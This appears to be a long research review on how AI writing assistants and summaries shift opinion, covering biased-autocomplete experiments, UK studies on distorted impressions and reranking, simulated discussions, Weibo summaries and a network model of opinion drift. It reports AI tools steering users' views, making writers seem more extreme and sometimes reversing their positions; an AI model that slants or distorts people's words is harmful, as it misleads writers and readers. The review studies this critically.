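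The students who wrote in favour of the unpopular policy became somewhat more favourable to it than those who wrote about something else. The effect size was 0.26 after the essay and 0.31 when the researchers measured change from an earlier survey. Reminding students that they could refuse made no difference, although many dissonance theorists hold that people must feel free to refuse before they will change their minds. Writing against their own view made students feel more uncomfortable and conflicted, which self-perception theory doesn't predict. But the students who felt most uncomfortable and conflicted ended up least favourable to the policy, so discomfort doesn't seem to have driven the change. Vaidis and colleagues could not rule out a simpler explanation, that the students persuaded themselves by thinking up reasons.

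Dissonance is an even less natural explanation for the experiments with assistants. Nobody told those participants which side to take, and most saw nothing unbalanced in the suggestions, so they had less reason to feel they had written against their own views.

For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues had 19 people write about social media with a biased assistant, then showed each of them a replay of the session and asked what they had been thinking. Many had stopped developing their own ideas whenever a suggestion appeared and instead considered whether they agreed with it. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". Another recalled, "I started thinking less about the pros." Some participants resisted, but they tended to argue against the AI's points, which kept them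 on the subjects it had raised.

The participants felt in control throughout because they could reject or edit any suggestion, but they could not choose which ideas the assistant offered. A writer who accepts only statements they agree with can still produce a one-sided essay if all the suggestions support the same side.

Bhat and colleagues also reanalysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment, sorting the suggestions and essays into 20 topics. Addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text its users produced. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that a participant would write about it by 3.97. When the researchers counted only words participants had typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. That would raise the share of people mentioning a topic from 20% to about 29%, for example.

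These odds probably overstate the assistant's influence, because autocomplete continues what the writer has already typed. A person who begins a sentence about loneliness is likely to receive suggestions about loneliness. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem, and it also indicates that the assistant influenced what people wrote. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people without one, and people with the favourable assistant wrote more about global connections.

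On balance, an explanation based on attention fits the data best. It can explain why people who accepted no suggestions still shifted, since they had read them, and why suggested topics appeared in text people typed themselves. But attention to the arguments isn't enough on its own, because the list in the 2026 experiment had a weaker effect.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues described this last result differently in two versions of their abstract. In the preprint, they attributed the assistant's extra influence partly to people incorporating biased viewpoints into their own writing. In the published version, reproduced in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, they conclude only that greater accessibility of the biased information does not fully explain the effect. The published wording is safer because the assistant also differed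 from the list in timing and repetition.

A combination of the two ideas seems plausible. The assistant may influence which arguments a writer considers, and the writer may then find them more convincing after developing them with examples from their own life. This might also explain why the warnings failed, since warning people that the suggestions are biased doesn't give them the opposing arguments they would have thought of on their own.

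### How far the results apply to tools on social networks

The researchers deliberately gave these assistants a strong bias. Ordinary models also lean to one side on many issues without being told to, but less consistently, so their effect on users' opinions may well be smaller. The experiments are more direct evidence of what a company could do by writing an opinion into its system prompt than of what ordinary models do. Mor Naaman, a co-author of both studies, called deliberate bias "a very plausible scenario" in a statement quoted by Scientific American.

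The type of tool probably matters as well. Someone who presses "Improve my post" has already worked out what to say, so the tool can't interrupt their thinking as autocomplete does. Naaman follows this reasoning in his own work, and told Science News that he asks AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts. An editing tool could still influence authors who come to regard its version as their own. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), writers preferred an AI-written paragraph to their own in 63% of cases. But the autocomplete experiments can't show how large that influence would be.

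Participants in the 2023 study were volunteers from the recruitment website Prolific, who received $1.50 for about six minutes' work. They had less reason to choose their words carefully than someone posting to colleagues under their own name. Six in ten leaned liberal, so the sample did not represent Americans as a whole.

Most of the direct evidence on autocomplete described here comes from one group of researchers. Jakesch, Bhat and Naaman worked on both sets of experiments and on *Reactive Writers*, which reuses the 2023 data. The second experiment of 2026 usefully replicates the result with new topics and a newer model, but the same finding from an unconnected laboratory would be stronger evidence. In 2024, Fisher and colleagues described the results on autocomplete as mixed, citing 2023 work by Wambsganss and colleagues alongside the study by Jakesch and colleagues.

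Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured only short-term effects. *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (2025) offers some indirect evidence on how long such changes last. Its participants wrote or debated from their own political perspective or the opposite one, and their positions were still somewhat shifted two to six weeks later, though less than at first. However, they did not use a biased assistant, and those who took the opposite side did so knowingly.

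Naaman told Science News that changing 20,000 minds in Pennsylvania would be enough to flip an election. The experiments measured what people said about an issue soon after writing about it, so they don't support a forecast about election results. Voters also hear from friends, campaigns and the news in the weeks before an election, and may choose a candidate for reasons unrelated to that issue.

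## Experiments on readers of AI-assisted posts

If an AI tool makes a hesitant supporter of a policy sound firm, readers will overestimate that person's support. This is an example of distortion, a systematic difference that AI assistance causes in how readers see a writer or the writer's opinion. Classifiers can score the stance of a text, but only readers can report their impression of its author.

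The largest study of such impressions is *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*. Paul Röttger and three colleagues ran its five preregistered experiments between June 2025 and June 2026. 2,939 people took part as writers and 19,889 others as readers, all of them living in the UK.

### How AI changed readers' impressions

In the main experiment, 1,501 writers each responded to three political statements from a pool of 100, such as "The UK should mandate COVID-19 vaccinations for all eligible citizens." The pool contained as many left-wing statements as right-wing ones. For each statement, the writers rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons as bullet points, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words.

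Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or GPT-4o then produced another paragraph for the same writer. The model either drafted it from only the agreement score or only the bullet points, or edited the writer's finished paragraph after being asked to "rewrite" or "improve" it. The writers could change the AI's paragraph before anyone else saw it.

Each of 10,017 readers then rated ten paragraphs on 29 traits, including how clear the text was, how confident the writer seemed and how much the writer probably earned. On average, ten people rated each paragraph. The researchers didn't tell readers who had written the paragraphs or that AI might be involved.

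When writers used AI, readers saw them as 4.5 points more extreme in their political opinions on a 100-point scale, and 7.8 points more confident. Readers also saw them as more knowledgeable, more positive in their emotions and more likely to come from a privileged background. The more positive tone is consistent with the idea that a tendency toward upbeat wording caused some of the shifts in the Twitter posts.

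A change of 4.5 points would be hard to notice in a single paragraph. But it is an average, so it doesn't cancel out as more people use the tool. The effect was also largest when the model worked from bullet points, and many people use drafting tools this way.

AI assistance made readers' impressions of the writers less accurate. The researchers measured this by comparing the impressions with the writers' descriptions of themselves on the same questions. They wanted to check whether the AI was correcting a fault in the originals, since many people write less clearly or more timidly than they think, and a tool could bring out what they really meant.

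A tool can make both camps look more extreme without moving the average, so greater extremity doesn't imply directional bias. The 4.5-point figure doesn't show whether either side gained.

### Why writers accepted the changes

The researchers asked the writers to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion. The writers edited it in only 23% of cases, and their edits were smaller than the researchers had expected. The writers then chose which paragraph they would use to explain their opinion to someone, and usually preferred the AI's version.

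They did care how they came across. In a separate set of questions, they were most willing to let AI make their writing seem clearer and more relevant. They were least willing to let it make them seem more extreme or less open to changing their minds, and most of them objected to seeming more extreme.

The changes writers wanted tended to come with changes they disliked. Readers who thought a writer was confident also tended to think the writer was extreme, with a correlation of 0.60 (1 would be a perfect match). The correlation between clarity and extremity was 0.52. A writer who picks the clearer and more confident paragraph is therefore likely to pick the more extreme one too. Checking sentence by sentence may not help much, because a writer can agree with every sentence in a paragraph that sounds more certain than they are.

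The researchers repeated the experiment with 669 new writers to test whether a disclaimer about these effects would make them more careful. Writers who saw the disclaimer had to acknowledge it in a pop-up before they could edit the AI's paragraph and again before they chose between the two paragraphs. One version mentioned greater clarity and relevance, another mentioned seeming more extreme and less open-minded, and a third mentioned all four effects. A control group saw no disclaimer.

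The disclaimers made no reliable difference to how often writers edited the AI's text or preferred it. Between 154 and 185 people saw each version, so the experiment could have missed a small effect, but it is good evidence against a large one. The warnings about biased autocomplete had also failed to protect writers' own opinions. These results cast doubt on the idea that an editing tool is safe because the user approves every post.

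### Attempts to reduce the distortion

The researchers next tried to correct the tool itself, in an experiment with another 769 writers and 2,543 readers. This time the models worked only from bullet points. The uncorrected models made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme.

As the simplest remedy, the researchers added 113 words to the prompt, explaining that AI assistance makes writers seem more extreme and that most writers dislike this, and asking the model not to distort the writer's stance. Any improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Gemma had also shifted the Twitter posts despite an instruction to preserve their meaning, yet it readily produced politically slanted text when instructed to. It may be easier to give a model a political lean through its instructions than to stop it from changing a user's stance.

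The other remedy, reranking, generated several paragraphs and chose the one that best matched the writer's own level of extremity. This requires estimating how readers would have seen a paragraph the writer had written alone. The researchers trained two versions of GPT-4.1 on the readers' ratings from the main experiment. One predicted the stance, from 0 to 100, that readers would see in a finished paragraph. The other used a writer's bullet points to predict the stance readers would have seen in that writer's unaided paragraph.

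For each set of bullet points, the writing model produced ten candidates. The system then calculated how much more extreme each candidate was than the writer's own text was likely to be:

δ = |s − 50| − |t − 50|

Here s is the predicted stance of the candidate, t is the predicted stance of the writer's unaided paragraph, and 50 is the neutral midpoint. A positive δ means the candidate is too extreme, and a negative δ means it is too moderate. The system multiplied the size of δ by 0.688 if δ was positive and by 0.448 otherwise, then chose the candidate with the smallest result. The weights reflect how many writers had objected to each kind of change.

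Suppose the writer's predicted stance, t, is 70 and two candidates score 74 and 65. The first is 4 points too extreme, so its penalty is 4 × 0.688 = 2.75. The second is 5 points too moderate, so its penalty is 5 × 0.448 = 2.24. The system chooses the second because its penalty is lower, even though the first is closer to t.

Reranking cut the increase in extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4, a reduction of 54.6% before rounding. Prediction errors may account for some of the remaining increase. On new texts, the model that rated paragraphs was off by 6.15 points on average, and the model that worked from bullet points was off by 9.28. Larger models and more training data improved the predictions, so a company with many users could probably do better.

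The formula compares how far texts are from the midpoint but ignores which side they are on, so a candidate that scored 30 would count as a perfect match for a writer at 70. This matters for social networks because the models that edited Twitter posts sometimes reversed an author's position. A system for such posts would also need to compare sides.

Writers also liked the corrected paragraphs less, strictly preferring the AI's version to their own in 48.8% of cases, compared with 58.9% without the correction. Reranking had reduced the AI's boost to qualities they valued, by about 27% each for confidence and clarity and by 17% for apparent knowledge. In general, the more closely a trait was associated with extremity, the more the correction weakened it.

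This gives companies a commercial reason not to fix the distortion, since a more faithful tool may be less popular. But the writers' preference for AI text fell by only about ten percentage points, and nearly half still chose it over their own, so a company could make its tool less distorting and keep most of its appeal. Like Abdulhai and colleagues, the researchers suspect that training on people's ratings caused the distortion.

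### Effects on trust and persuasion

In June 2026, the researchers used a trust game with 802 new readers to test whether these changed impressions affect what readers do. In each of four rounds, a reader received 20p and decided how much of it to give to the writer of a paragraph. The reader understood that the writer would receive three times that amount and could return some of it. A reader who gave away 10p would end up with 25p if the writer returned half of the tripled sum. In fact, the writers made no decisions, and the researchers returned half of the tripled sum to every reader.

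Readers gave AI-assisted authors 1.56p more than unassisted ones. The difference depended on how much the AI had changed readers' impressions in the main experiment. The researchers had chosen 200 pairs of paragraphs with low average distortion across 20 traits and 200 with high average distortion. AI-assisted authors received 0.58p more in the low-distortion pairs and 2.49p more, about an eighth of the 20p, in the high-distortion pairs.

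Another 7,996 people read paragraphs from the same collection and gave their own opinions before and after each one. On a 100-point scale, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further towards the paragraph's position than human-written ones did. The difference was 2.87 points in the high-distortion pairs and was not significant in the low-distortion pairs.

The researchers conclude that these effects come specifically from AI that distorts, rather than from AI assistance in general. The pattern supports this, but it has another possible explanation, because the researchers sorted existing pairs by distortion instead of assigning it at random. A vague or badly organised paragraph leaves an AI more to improve, so the high-distortion pairs may contain more weak originals. Readers would then trust the AI version more because they were comparing it with worse writing. A better test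 would use reranking to produce a more distorted and a less distorted version of the same person's opinion.

Whatever makes AI-assisted posts more persuasive, this effect adds to that of their being more extreme. Readers of such a post may overestimate how strong its author's view is and also move slightly further towards that view themselves. This can happen even if they don't use AI tools or know that the author did.

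### AI tools in live discussions

Readers on a social network can also reply to, react to and ignore each other. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) studied this in a simulated network with 680 Americans. They ran the experiment in January 2025 and published it in *Scientific Reports* in 2026.

Participants in groups of five had ten minutes to discuss each of three topics: cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. Some groups had no AI, and each of the others had one of four tools running on GPT-4o. A chat assistant answered questions alongside the discussion. Conversation starters offered ideas for a reply. A feedback tool commented on a draft, leaving the author to revise it. A suggestion tool wrote three complete replies to a comment, one agreeing, one neutral and one disagreeing.

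The tools helped people take part. Participants wrote longer comments with all four, averaging about 29 words with the chat assistant and 19 without AI. Those with the chat assistant or the suggestions became more likely to say that AI would encourage them to join online discussions. Using a conversation starter raised the odds of receiving a reply by about 35%, and the starters also spread comments more evenly among group members. This more even participation could matter for public opinion, because a few very active users can otherwise make their views seem more common than they are.

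Many people used the AI to help them think rather than to produce finished text. Nearly a quarter of the 960 questions to the chat assistant were requests to check facts, and the share rose to 40% in the discussion about oats. Only 13 to 16% of comments in the chat groups reused the assistant's wording. People using the feedback tool often left their comments about cats unchanged, but when they revised comments on basic income, they most often strengthened the argument. They were also more likely to feel that they shared values with the others in their group (42.5%, up from 33.9%).

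All four tools led readers to leave more "dislike" reactions, and none improved participants' overall view of the comments. Participants in the groups with the chat assistant or conversation starters found the comments less informative and lower in quality. Møller and colleagues also report lower ratings for replies with every tool except the suggestions. But in their regression on each person's average rating, only the drop for conversation starters was statistically clear, at 0.29 points on a five-point scale.

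The researchers also conclude that AI lowered the quality of later comments by people who weren't using it. This design makes that hard to establish, because everyone in an AI group had access to the same tool. The experiment also had only about 25 groups for each tool. People in the same group read the same comments and influence each other, so the 680 participants provide less independent evidence than 680 people tested separately would.

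The suggestion tool gave the three positions equal space, but participants picked the agreeing reply 49% of the time, the neutral one 30% and the disagreeing one 21%. A thread can therefore still lean towards agreement when a tool offers balanced options. The tool may not have caused this, as people might have agreed just as often in their own words. The share of agreeing replies was higher for basic income (51%) than for cats (43%). The researchers interpret this as a wish to avoid conflict on divisive subjects, but the difference could be due to chance.

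These results seem to contradict the British experiments, in which AI made writers appear more competent. One difference is that the American participants had reason to suspect AI use, while the British readers did not. Americans in groups with an AI tool believed that 38% to 44% of the others were using AI, compared with 14% in groups without one. Many described the AI text as generic or robotic. Polished prose is also less out of place in the opinion paragraphs the British readers saw than in quick comments about cats.

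### Summaries of discussions

Tools that give readers context influence them before they reply. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) describes two preregistered experiments that tested summaries of discussions on simulated networks. The summaries improved the quality of people's comments and did not systematically make them more toxic or negative. The summaries also reduced engagement with the threads, perhaps because people who had read a summary felt less need to read or answer the comments.

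People's comments also became closer in meaning to the AI's summary. Heseltine and colleagues describe the summaries as anchors that shape what people discuss. Autocomplete suggestions similarly influenced the topics writers raised. People can still disagree when their comments cover similar content, since they can take opposite sides of the same argument. But an argument that a summary leaves out is less likely to appear in the replies, so people who read the thread later are less likely to see it.

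The form of a summary also affects readers' opinions. In *Narratives and Perspectives*, Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026) showed 144 people simulated discussions with two kinds of AI summary. One gave the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed, and the other described the main arguments in prose. The percentages made people conform to the majority more than the comments alone did. The prose summaries made polarised threads look more balanced than they were, and people changed their opinions less.

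An accurate summary can therefore still influence opinion. If 80% of commenters support a proposal, reporting this correctly puts pressure on other readers to agree, although commenters may not represent the public. The prose summaries gave readers a less accurate picture of the thread, which seems to have made them less swayed by the majority. A platform that wants to be neutral would have to decide which effect is worse, and 144 participants are too few to determine the size of either effect.

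### Differences between the experiments and real networks

The British researchers acknowledge that their participants, who had little at stake, may have edited less than people do when their reputation is at risk, but nobody has measured the difference. An employee who writes about a political issue on LinkedIn might read the AI's version more carefully than a paid volunteer, because colleagues and future employers will see it. The employee might also value the more confident version more than a volunteer would.

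Readers in the experiments also knew nothing about the writers. On a real network, they may know the writer personally, or at least see a name, a photograph and earlier posts. Someone who has argued with a cautious friend for years is unlikely to decide that the friend is an extremist because of one polished paragraph. Distortion probably matters more for posts by strangers, whom readers judge mostly by the text.

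Repeated exposure to AI-assisted posts could weaken their effects or strengthen them. Readers who see such posts every day may learn to discount confident prose, and if everyone sounds confident, nobody is trusted more for it. But a small distortion in hundreds of posts could gradually change what readers believe about public opinion as a whole. Experiments that use a ten-minute discussion or a set of ten paragraphs can't show which happens.

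The persuasion experiment measured readers' opinions immediately after they read each paragraph. A shift of one or two points might fade within days, or it might grow as the reader sees similar posts. To find out, researchers would need to question the same people again weeks later, ideally after they had used a social network with AI tools. Readers may also respond differently when they know AI helped write a text.

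Some evidence comes from a real network, the large Chinese platform Weibo, which introduced AI summaries of trending hashtags in 2024. *Positivity Bias in AI-Generated Summaries of User-Generated Content* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) compared 2,421 of these summaries with about 644,000 posts under the same hashtags. It scored the emotional tone of each text, usually between −2 (negative) and 2 (positive). The posts averaged 0.39, the smaller set the AI drew on averaged 0.45, and the summaries averaged 1.04. Most of the extra positivity therefore arose when the AI wrote the summaries, not when the system selected the posts.

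At the time, Weibo provided summaries for only some hashtags, so Liu and Zhang could compare how the tone of later posts changed with and without one. Neither positive nor negative summaries made a measurable difference. The change in tone under hashtags with a positive summary differed from the change under hashtags without one by −0.041 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

This result is a useful check on the simulated experiments, in which participants were shown the AI's text. On Weibo, users had to open a hashtag, scroll down to a collapsed summary and click on it, and many probably never did. The study measured emotional tone rather than stance, so it could have missed people who changed their minds about an issue without sounding happier or angrier. By May 2025, Weibo had given the summaries their own tab on its website, where more people are likely to read them.

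## A mathematical model of opinion in a network with AI

Most experiments on readers end after a few paragraphs or a short discussion. On a social network, readers then write their own posts, which an AI tool may edit before other people read them. Tsirtsis and colleagues built a mathematical model of this cycle to find out whether a small bias in the tool stays small. The model shows the conditions under which a small bias would grow, but it can't show what has happened on any real platform.

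### How opinions spread without AI

The model is based on one that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Each person has an original opinion, measured on the same 0 to 1 scale as the stance scores. At every step, people form a new opinion by averaging their original opinion with the current opinions of their neighbours (the people who influence them). A person's stubbornness, λ, is the weight they give their original opinion.

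Suppose Ana's initial opinion is 0.2, her friends' opinions average 0.6 and her stubbornness is 0.3. Her new opinion is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.48. At each later step, she averages her friends' updated opinions with her initial opinion of 0.2, not her latest one, so her initial opinion always keeps a weight of 0.3.

In symbols, the opinion of person i at step t + 1 is

xᵢ(t + 1) = λᵢ xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

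Here xᵢ(0) is person i's original opinion, and Wᵢⱼ is the influence of person j on person i. The influences on each person add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average of the neighbours' opinions. Notation varies, and some texts, such as the survey *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), use λ for susceptibility, which is the reverse of stubbornness.

If nobody is stubborn, the formula becomes an older model by Morris DeGroot, in which people only average opinions and a well-connected group ends up agreeing. Friedkin and Johnsen added stubbornness, which allows disagreement to last.

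The model has a better experimental record than most of its rivals. According to *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017), experiments have validated it for small and medium-size groups. *Countering Election Sway* (2025) cites Friedkin and Francesco Bullo's stronger claim that no other framework of this kind has undergone a sustained series of experiments on people. Tsirtsis and colleagues list tests that include studies of book clubs and of the negotiations over the 2015 Paris climate agreement. People in such groups know one another and have a reason to listen. Applying the model to a social network means assuming that the same averaging also describes tens of thousands of strangers.

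### Adding an AI tool

The only change Tsirtsis and colleagues make to the original model is that people average the opinions they perceive their neighbours to have, rather than their neighbours' actual opinions. The AI transformation, f, is a function that turns the opinion a person holds into the opinion others perceive. With an editing tool, x is the opinion in the user's draft and f(x) is the opinion in the published version. With a tool like "Explain this post", x is the opinion in the post and f(x) is the opinion the explanation supports. If f(x) = x, the tool has no effect and the model is the same as the original.

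For the mathematical analysis, the researchers use a straight line:

f(x) = m x + (1 − m) v

The number m lies between 0 and 1, and v is the opinion that the AI leaves unchanged. The paper calls v the neutral point, although it need not be near the middle of the scale. The AI moves every other opinion a fraction 1 − m of the way towards v. If m is 0.8 and v is 0.7, each opinion moves a fifth of the way towards 0.7, so a post at 0.3 comes out at 0.38 and a post at 0.9 at 0.86.

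Putting this line into Friedkin and Johnsen's formula gives a person's new opinion three ingredients:

- the original opinion, with weight λ
- the neighbours' actual opinions, with weight (1 − λ)m
- the AI's opinion v, with weight (1 − λ)(1 − m)

With λ = 0.3 and m = 0.8, the weights are 0.30, 0.56 and 0.14, which add up to 1. The last term has the same form as one more neighbour whose opinion is always 0.7, which Tsirtsis and colleagues call an "invisible neighbor". Even a weight of 0.14 can matter, because this neighbour influences everyone and its opinion never changes, whereas an ordinary neighbour influences a limited group of people and is influenced by them in turn.

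The tool's direct push on each person depends on the gap between v and the average opinion their neighbours would have held without AI. With v at 0.7, the tool pulls someone whose neighbours average 0.85 down towards 0.7, even if it pulls most of the population up. These pushes then spread along the links to neighbours of neighbours.

A straight line of this kind always brings opinions closer together, as it did with the posts at 0.3 and 0.9, so it can't represent the distortion in the British experiments, where AI made writers look more extreme. The formulas below describe only directional bias.

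### How far the average moves

To get a simple result for the whole population, Tsirtsis and colleagues assume that everyone is equally stubborn and that influence is balanced. Influence is balanced when each person's influence on others adds up to 1, just as the influence on that person does. A network of friends who influence each other equally meets this condition, while a network with a few celebrities and many followers doesn't.

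Balance makes the calculation short, because nobody counts for more than anybody else. The average opinion that people perceive is then just the average of all the edited opinions. Call the starting average a and the final average A. Once opinions have settled, another step leaves the average unchanged, so

A = λa + (1 − λ)[mA + (1 − m)v]

Moving the terms with A to the left gives

A × [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)] = λa + (1 − λ)(1 − m)v

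The final average is therefore a compromise between the starting average and the AI's opinion, with weights λ and (1 − λ)(1 − m). Without AI, m is 1 and the average stays at a, so any difference between A and a comes from the tool. That difference is

A − a = (1 − m)(v − a) × (1 − λ) / [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)]

The part before the multiplication sign, (1 − m)(v − a), is the one-off bias, the average change the AI makes to opinions before people influence one another. The fraction after it shows how much the network enlarges or shrinks that bias.

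If a population leans slightly against a proposal, with a starting average of 0.45, and λ, m and v stay at 0.3, 0.8 and 0.7, the one-off bias is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The factor is 0.7 / (0.3 + 0.14), or about 1.59. The average rises by about 0.08 and settles at 0.53, so the population now leans in favour of the proposal.

In the first step, people perceive opinions that are 0.05 too high but give them only 70% of the weight, so the average rises by 0.035. In the second step, they pass on 56% of that rise to one another, and the AI edits their posts again. The successive rises are 0.035, 0.0196, about 0.011 and so on, each 56% of the one before. The average goes from 0.45 to 0.485 and then to 0.505, passing the midpoint at the second step. The extra movement comes from old edits, whose effects keep circulating in the network while the AI makes new edits that are no larger.

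However, a minority of strong supporters can lift the average opinion above 0.5 while most people remain below it, so the formula doesn't predict the result of a vote.

The factor exceeds 1 only if m(1 − λ) is greater than λ. With m = 0.8, this requires a stubbornness λ below about 0.44. If people give at least half the weight to their original opinions, the network shrinks the bias, whatever the tool does. The table below shows variations of the example, all with a starting average of 0.45 and v = 0.7.

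| Situation | λ | 1 − m | One-off bias | Factor | Final average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.050 | 1.59 | 0.530 |
| More stubborn people | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.050 | 0.59 | 0.479 |
| Less stubborn people | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.050 | 3.21 | 0.611 |
| Less stubborn people and a much milder tool | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 7.63 | 0.488 |
| Only 60% of people use the tool | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.030 | 1.82 | 0.505 |

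When people are more stubborn, the same tool moves the average opinion by only 0.03, and the population stays against the proposal. The row for 60% use assumes that the users are a random sample, so the average pull towards v is 60% of 0.2. The shift is then about 0.055, more than two-thirds of what it would be if everybody used the tool. Getting some people to stop using it would therefore reduce the shift by a smaller proportion than it reduces use.

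The row for the much milder tool has the largest factor but the second-smallest shift, after the row for more stubborn people. A large factor means only that the final shift is large compared with the one-off bias, which may be tiny. The final average is a compromise between a and v, so the shift can never exceed the gap between them, which is 0.25 here.

The formula is much more sensitive to stubbornness than this ceiling might suggest. As λ approaches zero, the final average approaches v even if the tool is only slightly biased, because nothing holds people to their initial opinions. Judging how much AI tools matter therefore requires a good estimate of how firmly people hold their opinions, which the study of texts by Tsirtsis and colleagues doesn't provide.

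### Simulations on real networks

Because real influence is not balanced and real edits are not linear, the researchers ran simulations on a network of 81,306 Twitter users with about 1.7 million follower links, using data published in 2012. They repeated the simulations on a Facebook network of 4,039 users and a Google Plus network of 107,614.

They estimated the transformations from Gemma-3-12B's edits in their experiment on texts. For each possible starting score, they averaged the new scores of texts that had started near it, giving more weight to the closest ones. This produces a curve for each topic whose shape follows the data.

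Each simulation began by assigning every user a leaning at random. In the main setting, 40% of users started with an opinion of around 0.75 and the rest with one of around 0.25, for an average of about 0.45. Stubbornness averaged 0.3 and varied slightly between users. A fixed share of users had all their posts passed through the AI, while everyone else's posts stayed as they were. Each simulation ran for 100 steps and was repeated 20 times with new random draws.

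Without AI, the average opinion on abortion stayed on the "against" side. As the share of AI users rose, the average became more favourable, in line with Gemma's bias on that topic. The researchers then fixed the share at 60% and compared the transformations across all their topics. The more a transformation favoured one side, the further the long-run average tended to lie towards that side.

They also varied the population for the abortion transformation. Opinion always shifted toward the AI's bias, and it shifted more when people were less stubborn. The shift was largest when the population was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the smaller camp. This fits the idea of the invisible neighbour, because one more voice matters most when the others are evenly split.

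In these runs, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times as large as the average one-off bias. That ratio does not necessarily mean a very large change of opinion, because the bias may be small. Tsirtsis and colleagues print the ratios as numbers but show the shifts only as shades of colour in a chart, and they do not state the absolute shift behind the 8.9 ratio. If the average one-off bias were 0.005, the shift would be about 0.045. If it were 0.03, the shift would be about 0.27, more than a quarter of the whole scale.

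The larger ratios call for caution because they can come from dividing a modest shift in opinion by a very small one-off bias. In the linear version, a factor of 8.9 requires a stubbornness of about 0.1 or less and a very mild tool, which has a small one-off bias. With the estimated curves, the one-off bias can also be small because the AI raises some opinions and lowers others, so the changes almost cancel. And 8.9 is the highest value over many combinations of settings, not a typical one.

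The bends in the curves can also keep opinions from settling. With a straight line, opinions always settle, moving closer to their final state at every step. With the estimated curves, some users on Twitter and Google Plus kept changing their opinions indefinitely, though all users settled on Facebook, where links run in both directions. When stubbornness was high, opinions settled on all three networks. The average opinion settled in every case, which is why the reported results are averages. They are less informative about what would happen to a particular user.

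In their public summary of an earlier version of the study, Wachter and colleagues described these as simulations "using real-world social network data". The links are real, but the computer assigned opinions at random, without regard to who followed whom, so the simulated networks have no clusters of like-minded people. A follower link also shows only that one person could see another's posts, not how much those posts influenced them. The data consist of the circles around selected users, which may be more closely connected than Twitter as a whole.

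### Testing the assumptions

In the model, everyone who uses AI uses the same one. This is reasonable for a single platform with a built-in button, but people can also paste in text from other companies' chatbots. If half the people in the worked example used a tool with v = 0.7 and half used one with v = 0.3, the two pulls would average 0.5, and opinion would rise from 0.45 to only 0.466. In practice, different tools would cancel out less, because models from different companies tend to lean the same way. On topics where they do, the assumption of one shared AI is much more realistic.

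The model also assumes that the tool edits every post by its users in the same way, at every step. Real users skip the button on some days and reject some results. Writers in the British experiments rarely corrected the AI's paragraph, which makes constant use a more plausible assumption, but those writers had little at stake. The model errs in the other direction by assuming that editing a post never changes its author's mind. The autocomplete experiments suggest that writing with a biased assistant can do so, and adding this effect would probably make the shift larger.

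Readers in the model take posts at face value, so they don't correct for a tool that makes authors sound keener. If readers undid half of the tool's effect in the worked example, the final average would be 0.497 instead of 0.530, just short of the midpoint. The shift would fall by about 40% rather than by half, because the factor rises as the bias gets smaller. Full correction would remove the shift, but readers would need to know the direction and size of a bias that most people can't see.

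A step in the model has no set length of time. Wachter and colleagues told the public that biases could "gradually shift opinions across online communities", but the model can't be used to estimate how gradually. The worked example covers 90% of its total shift in four steps, which could represent four days or four years. Tsirtsis and colleagues also chose the stubbornness values, so the speed and size of the shift both depend on numbers that nobody measured on a social network. If a step represents one evening of reading posts about abortion, Ana's move from 0.2 to 0.48 in a single step seems far too large.

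The model leaves out outside influences such as court rulings, scandals and newspapers. News that stays at the starting average would act like extra stubbornness. Suppose people in the worked example gave it a weight of 0.3, taken from the weight on their neighbours. The average would end at 0.479, the same as if λ had risen to 0.6. If the news instead took an unfavourable position of 0.3, the average would fall to 0.413 with the tool and to 0.375 without it. An observer would see support declining and have no reason to suspect that an AI tool was keeping it from falling further. Polls alone could therefore hardly confirm the model's predictions, and Tsirtsis and colleagues call for a large study of users on a real platform.

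The model also treats each issue as a line between two poles, an assumption that *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks* (2019) states for the Friedkin-Johnsen model in general. A person who would allow abortion in some circumstances but not others has to be given a single position on that line. An edit that changes which circumstances a post mentions might influence what readers think without changing the post's score.

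In a variant of the simulations, Tsirtsis and colleagues relaxed two of their assumptions. People become less stubborn as the opinions around them move further from their original one. They also become less likely to use AI as their own opinions move away from the midpoint, perhaps because people with strong views prefer their own words. Two settings control how quickly stubbornness and AI use decline. With both at zero, the variant is close to the main simulation.

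In the variant where people's habits change, the long-run average opinion moved further in the direction of the AI's bias when AI use fell more quickly as opinions grew stronger, and less far when stubbornness fell more quickly. One would expect the opposite, since the first change reduces AI use and the second makes people easier to influence. In the main simulations, lower stubbornness and more AI users did increase the shift. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which makes the results hard to interpret. They show that opinion can still shift when people's habits change, but they are a poor basis for predicting how those habits would alter the size of the shift.

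### Other models of AI and opinion

People may not average all the opinions they encounter. In the bounded-confidence model of Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause, they consider only opinions close enough to their own. An AI tool might then have less influence if it makes a post so firm that readers on the other side ignore it, or more if it brings the post close enough to their opinions for them to consider it. Tsirtsis and colleagues mention an extension of this model by Li and colleagues (2026), in which conversational AI systems are separate members of the network with fixed opinions. This extension suits chatbots better than editing tools, because readers attribute an editing tool's words to the user.

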